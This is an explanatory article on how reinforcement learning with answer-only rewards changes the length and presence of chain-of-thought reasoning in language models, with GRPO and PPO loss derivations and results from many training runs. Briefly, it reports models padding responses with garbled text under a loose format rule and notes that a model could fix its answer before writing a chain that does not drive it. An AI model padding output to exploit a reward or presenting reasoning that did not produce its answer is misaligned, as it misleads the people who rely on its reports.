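# Does reinforcement learning shorten or remove reasoning in language models? The role of the base model

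## What the training rewards and what it leaves free

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps before it gives a final answer. OpenAI's o1 made such models popular in 2024, and about four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1 with details of how to train one, as Raschka recounts in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* (2026). In the training method, reinforcement learning, the model produces attempts at a task, a program scores them, and an update to the model's parameters makes high-scoring attempts more likely. On a mathematics problem, the score is usually 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. The steps before the answer are not scored separately. During training they can grow longer, shrink or disappear, and much depends on the model the training starts from.

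### Tokens, base models and chains of thought

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, pieces about the size of a short word. To produce a response, it computes a probability for every token that could come next, draws one, adds it to the text and repeats until it draws a special end token or hits a length limit. Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, write the next token as a draw $y^{k+1} \sim p(\cdot \mid x, y^{\le k})$, where $x$ is the prompt and $y^{\le k}$ is the tokens written so far. Each draw takes one forward pass, a single run of the network with a fixed number of sequential steps. Because each draw depends on $y^{\le k}$, the model can use intermediate results it has already written when it produces the answer. The response length is the number of tokens in the response.

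Models get their basic abilities from pretraining, in which they learn to predict the next token across a large body of text. A purely pretrained model completes text, so it may well follow a question with more questions. Developers therefore often add instruction tuning, further training on requests paired with good responses. Reinforcement learning can begin at either point. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a sibling of DeepSeek-R1, started from the purely pretrained DeepSeek-V3-Base, while the earlier DeepSeekMath-RL started from an instruction-tuned model. Many papers use "base model" only for the purely pretrained kind. Here it means the model before reinforcement learning begins, whether or not it has been instruction-tuned, because the question is what reinforcement learning changes.

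The line between the two kinds is blurry. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave several pretrained models 500 math questions without any added instructions. DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often, as one would expect of a model trained to complete text. The Qwen2.5 models answered every time, and Liu and colleagues suspect that their pretraining data included questions joined to their answers.

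A language model can answer a problem directly or write out its working first. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) asked a model how many apples a cafeteria has if it had 23, used 20 for lunch and bought 6 more. When the prompt contained a similar problem with only its answer, the model wrongly answered 27. When the example also included its working, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. The text a model writes before its final answer, such as this working, is called a chain of thought, or chain for short. A final answer with no chain before it is a direct answer, and direct-answer accuracy is how often a model is right when it answers that way.

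The chain and the answer are parts of one sequence of tokens, and Arora and Zanette note that typically nothing formally separates them. Some models put the chain in its own block between special tags. Some also have a thinking mode with that block and a non-thinking mode without it, and the template around the prompt selects the mode. A model in non-thinking mode can still work through a problem in its visible reply, so the mode doesn't guarantee a direct answer.

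### From a graded answer to an update

Suppose the apple problem is a training prompt. The model first produces several complete responses, called rollouts, which differ because the model draws its tokens at random. A grading program then compares the final answer in each rollout with the known answer and gives a correctness reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The grader doesn't check the chain, so a chain full of mistakes that happens to end on 9 earns the full reward. Such luck may be uncommon. Wei and colleagues read 50 correct responses to school-level word problems by hand and found two that had reached the right answer by coincidence.

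A reward of 1 means little until one knows how the other attempts fared. If every rollout earned 1, there is no reason to prefer any of them. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced and that DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) made famous, therefore compares the rollouts for one prompt with one another. In a group of $G$ rollouts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, rollout $i$ has the advantage

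$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

The numerator is the rollout's reward minus the group's average, and the denominator is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which measures how much they vary. If one of four rollouts for the apple problem is correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √0.1875, or about 0.433.

| Rollout | Final answer | Reward | Reward minus average | Advantage |
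|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain: 23 − 20 = 3, 3 + 6 = 9 | 9 | 1 | +0.75 | +1.73 |
| Chain with a slip: 23 − 20 = 3, 3 + 6 = 8 | 8 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| Direct answer | 27 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| Direct answer | 29 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

(Software that divides by $G - 1$ inside the standard deviation gets +1.5 and −0.5. The signs are the same.)

GRPO then gives every token in a rollout that rollout's advantage and updates the network so that tokens with a positive advantage become more probable in their context and tokens with a negative one less probable. In the correct chain, the words get +1.73, as does the final 9. In the chain with the slip, the correct step 23 − 20 = 3 gets −0.58, as does the mistake after it, because both steps share one reward. Over many prompts, much of this mismatch should average out, because sound steps precede right answers more often than unsound ones do.

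DeepSeek's reward did not depend on the reasoning trace, but the update changes the probability of every token in it, and in a long response nearly all the tokens belong to the trace. Raschka's statement that DeepSeek did not use the trace "for training or updating the model" is therefore true only of the reward.

GRPO keeps the model from moving too far at once in two ways. It computes the ratio of a token's new probability to its probability when the model sampled it, and gives no further credit for a change that moves this ratio outside a band around 1. It also subtracts a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model, usually the model from which training began. This penalty favors the base model's habits, whether long-winded or terse, but is often weak. *DeepSeekMath* gave it a weight of 0.04. *DeepSeek-R1* used 0.001 and replaced the reference copy every 400 steps, and Liu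 and colleagues dropped the penalty altogether.

With rewards of 1 and 0, the advantage depends only on the share $p$ of the group that is correct. Each correct rollout gets $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and each incorrect one gets $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training used groups of 16, where a lone success gets +3.87 and the fifteen failures get −0.26 each. When all the rollouts succeed or all of them fail, every reward equals the average, so the numerator is zero. The denominator is zero too, so implementations add a tiny constant to it, as *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) does in the same formula. Every advantage is then zero, and the group's rewards have no effect on the update.

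Liu and colleagues point out that if the base model cannot produce even one correct response to a problem, reinforcement learning has no reward signal with which to improve it. A base model that is right in 1% of its attempts will have at least one success in about 15% of groups of 16, and in about 47% of groups of 64, the size that *DeepSeekMath* used. The same arithmetic applies to kinds of response, such as a correct direct answer or a long chain. The base model's prior for a kind of response is the probability that it gives to that kind. If the prior for a correct direct answer is tiny, hardly any group will contain one, and the update can seldom reinforce it.

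### Why longer chains were a puzzle

The advantage formula does not refer to the chain. If one of the direct answers in the table had been 9 and the correct chain had instead ended in a wrong answer, the direct answer would have received +1.73 and the chain −0.58.

In the best-known example of such training, the responses of DeepSeek-R1-Zero grew steadily longer, although one might have expected training to remove the chain of thought. The chain itself receives no reward, it can run to thousands of tokens, each token is another chance for error, and a response that reaches the length limit before giving an answer scores 0.

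But a correctness reward doesn't favor brevity either. A developer who wants short responses has to add a length penalty, which lowers the score of longer ones. Without it, training will raise the probability of a chain of any length within the limit if the chain makes a right answer more likely. Wei and colleagues found that prompting for a chain more than doubled the accuracy of the largest GPT and PaLM models on GSM8K, a set of multi-step word problems. On problems that need a single step, the gains were very small or negative. These results come from prompting 2022 models, without reinforcement learning, but they suggest how rollouts within a group would compare. On multi-step problems, rollouts with a chain would mostly beat direct answers. On one-step problems, the two would roughly tie, so the reward wouldn't push the model to keep or drop the chain.

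DeepSeek-R1-Zero was also less free to drop its chain of thought than most accounts suggest. *DeepSeek-R1* describes a format reward for enclosing the reasoning in tags, equal in weight to the reward for correctness, although its introduction says the reward was based solely on the correctness of the final answer. The training template also told the model to reason before answering. An answer without reasoning therefore went against the prompt and lost part of the reward. Neither the format reward nor the template required *long* chains, so neither explains why the chains grew (Liu and colleagues trace some of the growth to the way GRPO's loss formula handles length). But we can't tell from this run whether the model would have kept reasoning without the format reward and this template.

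### Shorter, absent or idle

The claim that reinforcement learning "removes reasoning" can be an answer to any of three questions:

1. Do responses get shorter?
2. Does the chain disappear?
3. Does the chain that remains affect the answer?

Response length is the easiest of these to measure, since it only requires counting tokens, but it is the least informative. A model may stop restating the problem or checking its result a third time and still keep every step that matters. Arora and Zanette's training for short responses cut one model's tokens on GSM8K by about half at similar accuracy, but the shorter responses still contained a chain of reasoning.

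Finding out whether the chain of thought has disappeared requires counting the responses that have nothing before the final answer. Average length can be misleading, because a model that switches to direct answers on half its prompts and doubles the length of its chains on the other half has almost the same average as before. An empty thinking block isn't conclusive either, because the steps may have moved into the visible reply.

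Reading the chain isn't enough to show whether it affects the answer. One has to alter the chain and see what happens to the answer. Wei and colleagues ran two early tests of this on the models LaMDA 137B and PaLM 540B. In one, the prompt led the model to give its answer before its reasoning. In the other, the model wrote a row of dots in place of the reasoning, which gave it extra tokens with no content. In both tests, accuracy was about the same as with no chain. So for those models, on those problems, it mattered that the steps had content and came before the answer. The finding may not carry over to a model after reinforcement learning, because such a model could in principle determine its answer before writing the chain and still receive the same correctness reward.

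The amount of reasoning is now a standard setting in commercial models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family of July 2026 had roughly five or six effort levels per model, by Raschka's count, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises better results from fewer output tokens. Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen, generally available since November 12, 2026, has levels from low to extra high and defaults to high, while a predecessor defaulted to medium, according to Firerun's *Gemini 4 Hydrogen Reaches Firebase AI Logic and Rejects Old Settings* (2026). Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic announced on November 9 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), has five levels and also defaults to high. A lower level makes this model reason less, but Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* warns that at high effort and above it thinks before almost every reply, even a reply to a greeting.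 In the company's tests, an instruction to answer directly did not stop it from thinking at medium effort or above.

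## How response length changes during training

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the main reason people expect reinforcement learning to make reasoning longer, since its responses grew longer through almost all of its training. But other runs that reward correct answers have left response length unchanged or reduced it, in one case nearly to zero. These runs often differ in base model, data and token limit, so comparing their response lengths requires accounting for all three.

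### Steady growth in two large runs

As DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained on mathematics, coding and logic problems, its average response grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. The model has 671 billion parameters and trained for 10,400 updates, each on 32 questions. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics contest for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. At one point during training, the word "wait" suddenly became more common, as the model interrupted its solutions to recheck them.

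At step 8,200 of training, DeepSeek raised the limit on response length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens. Response length and accuracy both jumped at that step, and *DeepSeek-R1* attributes this to the new limit. The last part of the length curve therefore reflects the developers' choice of limit as well as the reward.

*Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) applied similar training to Ling-2.5-1T-Base, a purely pretrained model with a trillion parameters. Its algorithm keeps GRPO's advantage calculation but gives more weight to unlikely tokens and long responses. The reward again has one part for a correct answer and one for the format. Response length grew throughout the first stage of training, and after 3,600 steps the model solved 89.1% of AIME 2024. A related model with 104 billion parameters reached 71.7% after 5,200 steps.

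The response limit also changed during this run, starting at about 4,000 tokens and doubling every 800 steps until it reached 64,000. After 2,800 steps, the training data changed to harder problems, and the effects of these changes can't be separated in the main curve. A cleaner test compared limits of 16,000 and 32,000 tokens on the smaller model in the same family. The higher limit nearly doubled the average response length but raised the reward only slightly.

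Tang and colleagues conclude that the model lengthens its responses regardless of how difficult the problem is. A rise in average length can't show this, because the extra tokens could all have gone to difficult problems. Better evidence is that responses also kept getting longer on simple questions that the model answered correctly at the first attempt, which they call "length inertia". But they seem to select these questions anew from each batch. As the model improves, the selection includes harder questions, which tend to need longer responses. The average length could therefore rise even if the response to each question got no longer.

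### Problems that the model could already solve

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-Length Shift*, avoided this difficulty by fixing a set of questions for which every rollout was correct before training. As long as all the rollouts for a question stay correct, their advantages are zero, so the question creates no pressure toward longer responses. Responses to these questions still grew longer, on both training and held-out test questions.

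The growth must have come mostly from updates on other questions, since the same parameters produce the responses to all questions. The researchers counted words such as "however" and "wait", which often open a new stretch of reasoning. During training, these words became more common both on test problems that the model always solved and on problems that it solved less than 60% of the time, with a larger increase on the harder problems. This fits the paper's explanation that the model learns to recheck its work on hard problems and then does the same on easy ones, but it doesn't prove that explanation, because it shows only that the word counts and response lengths rose together.

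Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given responses, also lengthened responses to these easy questions when it began from the same model, so the effect is not specific to reinforcement learning.

Counting words is also a rough way to measure reasoning. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared a similar count with behaviors that GPT-4o identified in the responses, such as checking a result or abandoning a failed approach. In one model, DeepSeek-Math-7B, the listed words stayed rare throughout training while the behaviors became much more common, because many of the checks contained none of the words. A rising count of "wait" is therefore some evidence of more rechecking, but a flat count is little evidence against it.

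### Ten base models under one recipe

*SimpleRL-Zoo* mainly tested whether growth in response length depends on the base model. It applied one recipe to ten purely pretrained models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The recipe rewarded correctness but not format. The training set had about 8,000 problems from GSM8K and MATH, a collection of competition problems in five levels of difficulty. For each prompt, the model generated eight rollouts of up to 8,192 tokens. Training used GRPO without its usual division by response length, which is discussed in the next section.

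Responses grew longer in nine of the ten models, and accuracy rose in all ten. DeepSeek-Math-7B's responses grew from about 300 tokens to more than 1,200 within 80 iterations, and its average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 11.3% to 29.2%. Liu and colleagues also saw growth when they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH with a strict correctness reward, which shows that length can grow without a format reward. With ordinary GRPO, however, the responses kept lengthening after the reward had nearly stopped rising.

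Some of the added length was not reasoning. Many of Mistral-7B's responses hit the token limit, and Zeng and colleagues found incoherent text in a mixture of languages. In *Ring-Zero*, under a looser format rule, the model appended endless garbled text after its answer, and length rose sharply while the reward stayed the same. This stopped when the rule required the response to end right after the answer. Because of such cases, *SimpleRL-Zoo* also reports the average length of only the responses that ended on their own. For most of its models, that average rose too, and fewer than 5% of responses were cut off.

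Comparing all ten models is not quite fair because weaker models received easier problems and some received a simpler prompt. But Mistral-Small-24B and Qwen2.5-32B had the same hard problems (MATH levels 3 to 5), prompt and training settings. Checking and backtracking were almost absent from Mistral's responses at first but appeared in about half of them by the end, and its average accuracy rose from 27.6% to 49.6%. Qwen2.5-32B already checked and backtracked before training. The frequency of these behaviors barely changed and its responses lengthened only slowly, but its accuracy still rose from 45.9% to 61.9%. The difference in behavior most likely comes from the base models, though these differ in size as well as in pretraining.

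*SimpleRL-Zoo* also trained the same model on data of different difficulty. Qwen2.5-7B wrote longer responses when trained on hard problems and shorter ones when trained on GSM8K and the easiest level of MATH. Mistral-7B, a much weaker model, also wrote longer responses on the hard problems, but its accuracy did not improve because it seldom reached a correct answer and so had little reward to learn from. The length added by training on the same data can therefore be useful reasoning or filler, depending on the base model.

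In a further experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Mistral-Small-24B on short, high-quality solutions for 100 or 500 steps before reinforcement learning. Both fine-tuned versions started with higher accuracy than the base model, but during reinforcement learning their accuracy and response length leveled off at lower values than the base model's. The 500-step version leveled off lower than the 100-step version.

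Both prompts in *SimpleRL-Zoo* asked for reasoning, as did DeepSeek-R1-Zero's template, so neither study shows whether a model would keep its chain of thought if the prompt didn't ask for one.

### Flat curves, dips and plateaus

Qwen2.5-Math-7B was the only model in *SimpleRL-Zoo* whose responses did not lengthen. Its finished responses stayed about the same length under both GRPO and PPO, an older algorithm, while its average accuracy rose from 37.2% to 59.5%. Zeng and colleagues offer two reasons: the model can handle only about 4,000 tokens at a time, and it already did so well on MATH that it may have had little need for longer solutions. Their experiment doesn't test these reasons separately.

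*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) found that response length stayed flat with a different model. Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 466 tokens on MATH500, a test set of 500 MATH problems, before training. After reinforcement learning with various kinds of reward and data, every version averaged between 433 and 557 tokens. When Kwiatkowski and colleagues trained models on MATH with a correctness reward, length stayed flat for a Llama model and doubled for a Qwen model, so the dataset alone does not determine whether length grows.

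Mean length can also be misleading when a model often fails to stop. On Arena-Hard, a set of open-ended prompts, about a quarter of Qwen3-4B-Base's responses hit the cap of 4,096 tokens. Its mean response length was 1,444 tokens, but its median was 613. For General-Reasoner-4B, a reasoning model of the same size, only 4.2% of responses hit the cap. Its mean was lower, at 915 tokens, even though its median was higher, at 745. An early drop in mean length during the training of a purely pretrained model may likewise mean only that the model has learned to stop.

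That is a less likely reason for the dip in *Pushing the Boundaries of Natural Reasoning* (2026), because supervised fine-tuning came before the reinforcement learning. Over 120 steps, average length fell from 3,100 tokens to 2,850 and then returned to 3,100 to 3,200. The paper interprets the dip as the removal of redundant text. The reward includes an efficiency term, which could also have caused the dip, so the curve is weak evidence about the effect of a correctness reward alone.

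*LongWriter-Zero* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning grew at first and then leveled off when a model was trained to write long texts, a task with no correct answer. The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-32B, a purely pretrained model, with a reward that combined scores for the text's quality, its format and how close it came to a suitable length. The prompt told the model to plan in a thinking block before writing. Planning helped, since the model reached a rating of 1,221 in comparisons with other models' texts, while a version trained to write at once reached only 668. The researchers suggest that a plan soon becomes good enough and that further thinking leaves less room for the text. That would make the plateau partly a result of the 14,000-token limit on the whole output. This trade-off doesn't arise in mathematics problems, where the answer is short.

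### When responses shrink

Response length falls most clearly in models that already write at great length. DeepSeek trained a family of small models to imitate long chains of reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. The 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 15,498 tokens on AIME 2024 and solved 30.0% of the problems. After reinforcement learning, this model became DeepScaleR-Preview, which averaged 9,430 tokens and solved 40.3%, according to tests in *Anti-Length Shift*. On the much easier MATH500, length fell from 5,483 tokens to 3,102 and accuracy rose from 84.0% to 88.9%. A 7-billion-parameter model from the same family went from 13,088 tokens to 9,983 on AIME 2024 after similar training, with a small gain in accuracy.

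The growth that the same paper found on already-solved questions therefore does not always occur. The model in that experiment probably started with shorter responses, since fine-tuning lengthened them as well. Growth and decline are relative to the starting point, so a model whose reasoning has shortened considerably can still reason at far greater length than one whose reasoning has grown. Even after shortening, DeepScaleR-Preview's responses are about six times as long as those in the flat runs with Qwen3-4B-Base on the same test set.

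In *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), ordinary GRPO without a length penalty also slowly shortened responses until they settled at around 5,500 tokens.

Responses have also become shorter in training on programming problems. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen3 8B and GLM-Z1-9B, which had already learned to reason at length, on 374 basic Python problems. The reward was the share of tests that the program passed, with a penalty when the response contained no properly marked code. The median response became shorter, while the average score on new problems rose from 0.487 to 0.884 for Qwen3 and from 0.609 to 0.884 for GLM. Rollouts were limited to 4,096 tokens. If a model was still reasoning at that point, its response contained no program to test, so some of the improvement may come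 from finishing in time. Training on harder programming problems from LeetCode also shortened the responses of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

The most extreme fall is in a task that needs more listening than calculation. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a baseline with ordinary GRPO on about 40,000 questions about audio clips. They started from Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, an instruction-tuned model that accepts sound as well as text. After a brief plateau, response length fell almost to zero. The reward included a format term like DeepSeek-R1-Zero's, but it did not preserve the reasoning, presumably because a model can satisfy it with almost nothing between the reasoning tags.

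### Which comparisons are fair

The task may not explain the difference in response length between DeepSeek-R1-Zero and the audio model, because the two runs also differ in model size, instruction tuning, data and length of training. Most comparisons between runs from different papers have the same problem. Even the runs on DeepSeek-Math-7B, whose responses quadrupled in length, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whose responses stayed about the same length, differ in training set difficulty and token limit as well as base model.

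A few comparisons change only one thing, or nearly so:

- **Token limit.** In *Ring-Zero*, raising the limit from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens nearly doubled the average response.
- **Difficulty of the data.** In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Qwen2.5-7B wrote longer responses after training on hard problems and shorter ones after training on easy problems.
- **Base model.** Under the same conditions, Mistral-Small-24B acquired habits of checking that Qwen2.5-32B already had.
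- **Earlier fine-tuning.** Short solutions before reinforcement learning held down the later growth of Mistral-Small-24B.

*Anti-Length Shift* also makes a sound comparison of solved questions, because it follows the same questions through one run. The comparison shows that responses can get longer where the reward does not directly encourage it, but it does not show how often this happens in other models.

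The table below groups the main runs by the shape of their response-length curves. "Pretrained" means purely pretrained, and the last column lists anything in the reward other than a correct final answer.

| Pattern | Run | Starting model | Task | Other parts of the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | *DeepSeek-R1* (the Zero model) | Pretrained, 671 billion parameters | Mathematics, code, logic | Format |
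| Growth | Tang and colleagues | Pretrained, 1 trillion parameters | Mathematics | Format |
| Growth | Zeng and colleagues, nine models | Pretrained, 0.5 to 32 billion parameters | Mathematics, matched to the model's ability | None |
| Growth, then plateau | *LongWriter-Zero* | Pretrained, 32 billion parameters | Long texts | Quality, length and format; no correctness reward |
| Dip, then recovery | *Pushing the Boundaries of Natural Reasoning* | Fine-tuned on worked reasoning | Reasoning with formal checks | Structure and efficiency |
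| Flat | Zeng and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Pretrained with much mathematics, short context | Hard MATH problems | None |
| Flat | *Where and What to Reward?* | Pretrained, 4 billion parameters | MATH500 as the test | Varied between runs |
| Decline | Zeng and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | Pretrained, already strong at mathematics | Easy mathematics | None |
| Decline | DeepScaleR-Preview, tested in *Anti-Length Shift* | Trained to imitate very long chains | Mathematics | None |
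| Decline | Plesner and colleagues | Already trained to reason at length | Basic Python | Partial credit and a format penalty |
| Decline to almost nothing | Yu and colleagues, baseline | Instruction-tuned, 7 billion parameters | Questions about audio clips | Format |

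## How the loss formula favours longer or shorter responses

Some of the changes in length described above may be unrelated to better reasoning. The training program uses the advantages to compute a single number, the loss, and changes the model's parameters to lower it. GRPO's standard loss divides each rollout's contribution by the rollout's length. Two rollouts with the same advantage but different lengths can therefore affect the model very differently, and response length can change even when it doesn't affect the reward.

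### What the division does to each token

For one prompt with $G$ rollouts, and leaving out the penalty for drifting from the reference copy, the GRPO loss is

$$L = -\frac{\ell_1 + \dots + \ell_G}{G}, \qquad \ell_i = \frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{t=1}^{n_i}\min(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ c_{i,t}A_i)$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of tokens in rollout $i$, $A_i$ is its advantage, $\rho_{i,t}$ is the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one, and $c_{i,t}$ is the same ratio clipped to the band around 1. Before the first update on a batch, every ratio is 1, and the gradient weights the log-probability of each token in rollout $i$ by $A_i / (G\,n_i)$.

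Suppose a group has two correct rollouts, of 100 and 1,000 tokens, and two wrong ones of the same lengths. The mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1 for the correct rollouts and −1 for the wrong ones. The last column of the table shows what the weights would be if every token in the group counted equally.

| Rollout | Advantage | Weight per token in GRPO | Weight per token if all count equally |
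|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 tokens | +1 | +0.0025 | +0.00045 |
| Correct, 1,000 tokens | +1 | +0.00025 | +0.00045 |
| Wrong, 100 tokens | −1 | −0.0025 | −0.00045 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | −1 | −0.00025 | −0.00045 |

GRPO weights each token in the short answers ten times as heavily as each token in the long ones, both when it reinforces correct answers and when it penalizes wrong ones.

Once a rollout contains a mistake that will make its answer wrong, the model can stop soon or continue for another 900 tokens. Both choices lead to a negative advantage, but the penalty per token is a tenth as large if it continues, so the model learns to make its wrong responses longer. After a step that secures the right answer, it learns to finish quickly. The lengthening has more influence on average length when most rollouts fail, and the shortening has more when most succeed. Liu, Yin and colleagues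 (2026), in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, state as a rule that high accuracy during training leads to shorter responses and low accuracy to longer ones.

The rule applies only weakly to a model's initial choice between a short and a long response if both succeed equally often, because the advantages in a GRPO group add up to zero. Suppose a group has four short and four long rollouts, with three of each correct. Each correct rollout has an advantage of +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. At the first token, where the model commits itself to a short or a long response, the three correct short rollouts push towards a short response with a total weight of 3 × 0.58, and the wrong short one pushes away from it with a weight of 1.73, so they cancel out. The long rollouts cancel in the same way. Dividing by length shrinks both sides of each sum equally, so there is no pressure towards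 either length, however easy or hard the problem is. The division matters more after right and wrong rollouts have diverged, and when something upsets the balance between them. Liu, Yin and colleagues likewise judge that the bias does not have a very significant impact in GRPO itself, because the positive and negative contributions are generally balanced.

### The correction by Liu and colleagues

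Liu and colleagues pointed out the bias in 2025 and proposed a corrected algorithm, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO done right"). It divides by a constant, such as the token limit, instead of each rollout's own length. It also stops dividing the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. That division gives extra weight to questions that nearly all rollouts get right or nearly all get wrong. For a single success among 16 rollouts, it raises the advantage from 0.94 to 3.87, while for a success in an evenly split group, the increase is only from 0.5 to 1.

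Training runs that use PPO, an older algorithm than GRPO, can have the same bias. PPO's formula does not divide by response length, but Liu and colleagues found that all five of the open-source implementations they examined do. They suspect that programmers carried the division over from pretraining code, where it is harmless because every text fills the same fixed length.

When Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, response length kept rising with ordinary GRPO but leveled off after an initial rise with Dr. GRPO. On five mathematics benchmarks, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were substantially shorter than GRPO's, and its accuracy was about the same. They also compared the two methods on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with extra mathematical pretraining. Under GRPO, accuracy and length rose together, which a reader could easily take for the emergence of long reasoning. Dr. GRPO reached similar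 accuracy with much less added length.

Dr. GRPO changes two things at once, so these comparisons don't show how much of the effect comes from the division by length. Other experiments suggest that the extra tokens are mainly in wrong answers. Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. When they trained the model only on its own correct answers, response length stayed roughly constant. With GRPO, correct answers became slightly longer, while wrong ones first shortened and then became much longer.

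Part of that growth could come from selection, since the problems a model still gets wrong late in training are the harder ones. But the model trained only on correct answers also had harder problems left over, and its wrong answers stayed about as long as its right ones. It solved only 54% of the test puzzles, compared with 71% for GRPO. Learning from failures seems to have lengthened wrong answers and improved accuracy, but we can't conclude that the added length was pure waste or that it caused the improvement.

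In *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on either correct or wrong rollouts alone, so the two kinds could not offset each other. Dividing the loss by response length should then shorten responses when the model learns from correct rollouts and lengthen them when it learns from wrong ones. They did not report lengths for this test, but they measured how much scores fell when responses were capped at 8,192 tokens. On AIME 2024, the model trained on wrong rollouts lost 5.3 percentage points and the one trained on correct rollouts lost 3.8. With Liu and colleagues' correction, the losses were 4.9 and 3.7 points. If these losses are a fair sign of length, the model trained on wrong rollouts still wrote longer responses after the correction, so the division explains only part of the difference.

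### PPO and four unsolvable problems

Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, reached a similar conclusion about PPO by another route. PPO does not compare rollouts with one another. It trains a second network, the value network, to predict the eventual reward from any point in a response. If $V(s_t)$ is the prediction before token $t$, the surprise at that token is

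$$\delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

where $r_t$ is zero until the last token. The token's advantage is its own surprise plus a share of the later ones: $\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \lambda\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\delta_{t+2} + \dots$ The parameter $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how far back a surprise reaches.

Let $R$ be the surprise at the last token, when the grader's verdict arrives. The last token gets all of $R$, the one before it gets $\lambda R$, the next $\lambda^2 R$, and so on. For a long response, these shares add up to about $R/(1-\lambda)$. At the common setting of $\lambda = 0.95$ that is $20R$, however long the response is. Implementations then average over the $T$ tokens of the response, so

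$$\text{average loss} \approx -\frac{1}{T}\cdot\frac{R}{1-\lambda}$$

with an error of order $\epsilon/(1-\lambda)$, where $\epsilon$ is a bound on the size of the earlier surprises. If $R$ is −0.5, a wrong response of 1,000 tokens contributes a loss of 0.01 and one of 10,000 tokens contributes 0.001. For a correct response the sign flips, and the short one has the lower loss. Fatemi and colleagues conclude that PPO favors long responses when the model fails and short ones when it succeeds.

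At $\lambda = 1$, every token receives the full $R$. The sum then grows in proportion to $T$, but the averaging cancels this growth, so the main term of the loss is $-R$ at any length. However, errors in the value network's predictions accumulate over the whole response and make training unstable.

Researchers tested the theory on four olympiad-level problems from OlympiadBench that a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 failed to solve even after extensive sampling. They trained the model on these four alone, with a reward of −0.5 for a wrong answer in the required format. Every response received this reward, so the model had no correct answers to learn from. Its responses still grew longer, and the loss fell as they did.

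The constant reward makes this experiment valuable, because it rules out success as the cause of the growth. The matching curves of loss and length are weaker evidence, because the formula makes the loss shrink whenever responses get longer, whatever made them longer. An update also cannot lower the loss by extending a rollout that the model has already written, because it can change only the probabilities of tokens. A likelier explanation is that the model learns above all not to stop early. At $\lambda = 0.95$ the influence of the final surprise halves about every 14 tokens back from the end, so the punishment falls mostly on the end of the response, including the decision to stop. Because the loss is averaged over tokens, this punishment is ten times as strong in a response of 1,000 tokens as in one of 10,000.

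A run at $\lambda = 1$ could have distinguished between these explanations. Fatemi and colleagues tried one on four OlympiadBench problems, but the value network's training targets grew exponentially from about step 100.

### Does the numerator cancel the bias?

In the same paper, Fatemi and colleagues dispute the explanation behind Dr. GRPO. They argue that a longer response has a larger divisor but also more terms in the sum being divided, so the relationship between length and loss is less simple than Liu and colleagues imply.

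A GRPO rollout's total loss doesn't shrink as the rollout gets longer. In the example of four rollouts, the short correct answer has 100 tokens at 0.0025 each and the long one has 1,000 tokens at 0.00025 each, so both total 0.25. But the model learns through the push on each token, and the extra tokens in a long response don't make up for the weaker push on each one. For instance, each rollout has only one first token, and that token's push is a tenth as strong if it starts the long response instead of the short one.

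Their own theorem about conciseness relies on this fact. It states that when a short and a long correct response have equal advantages, the first tokens of the short one receive stronger reinforcement under similar conditions, because the ratio of the two lengths, $T_S/T_L$, is less than 1. That ratio comes from the division by length. The objection therefore corrects a loose claim about the size of the loss but does not refute Liu and colleagues' claim about updates. The shorter wrong answers under Dr. GRPO are also consistent with that claim.

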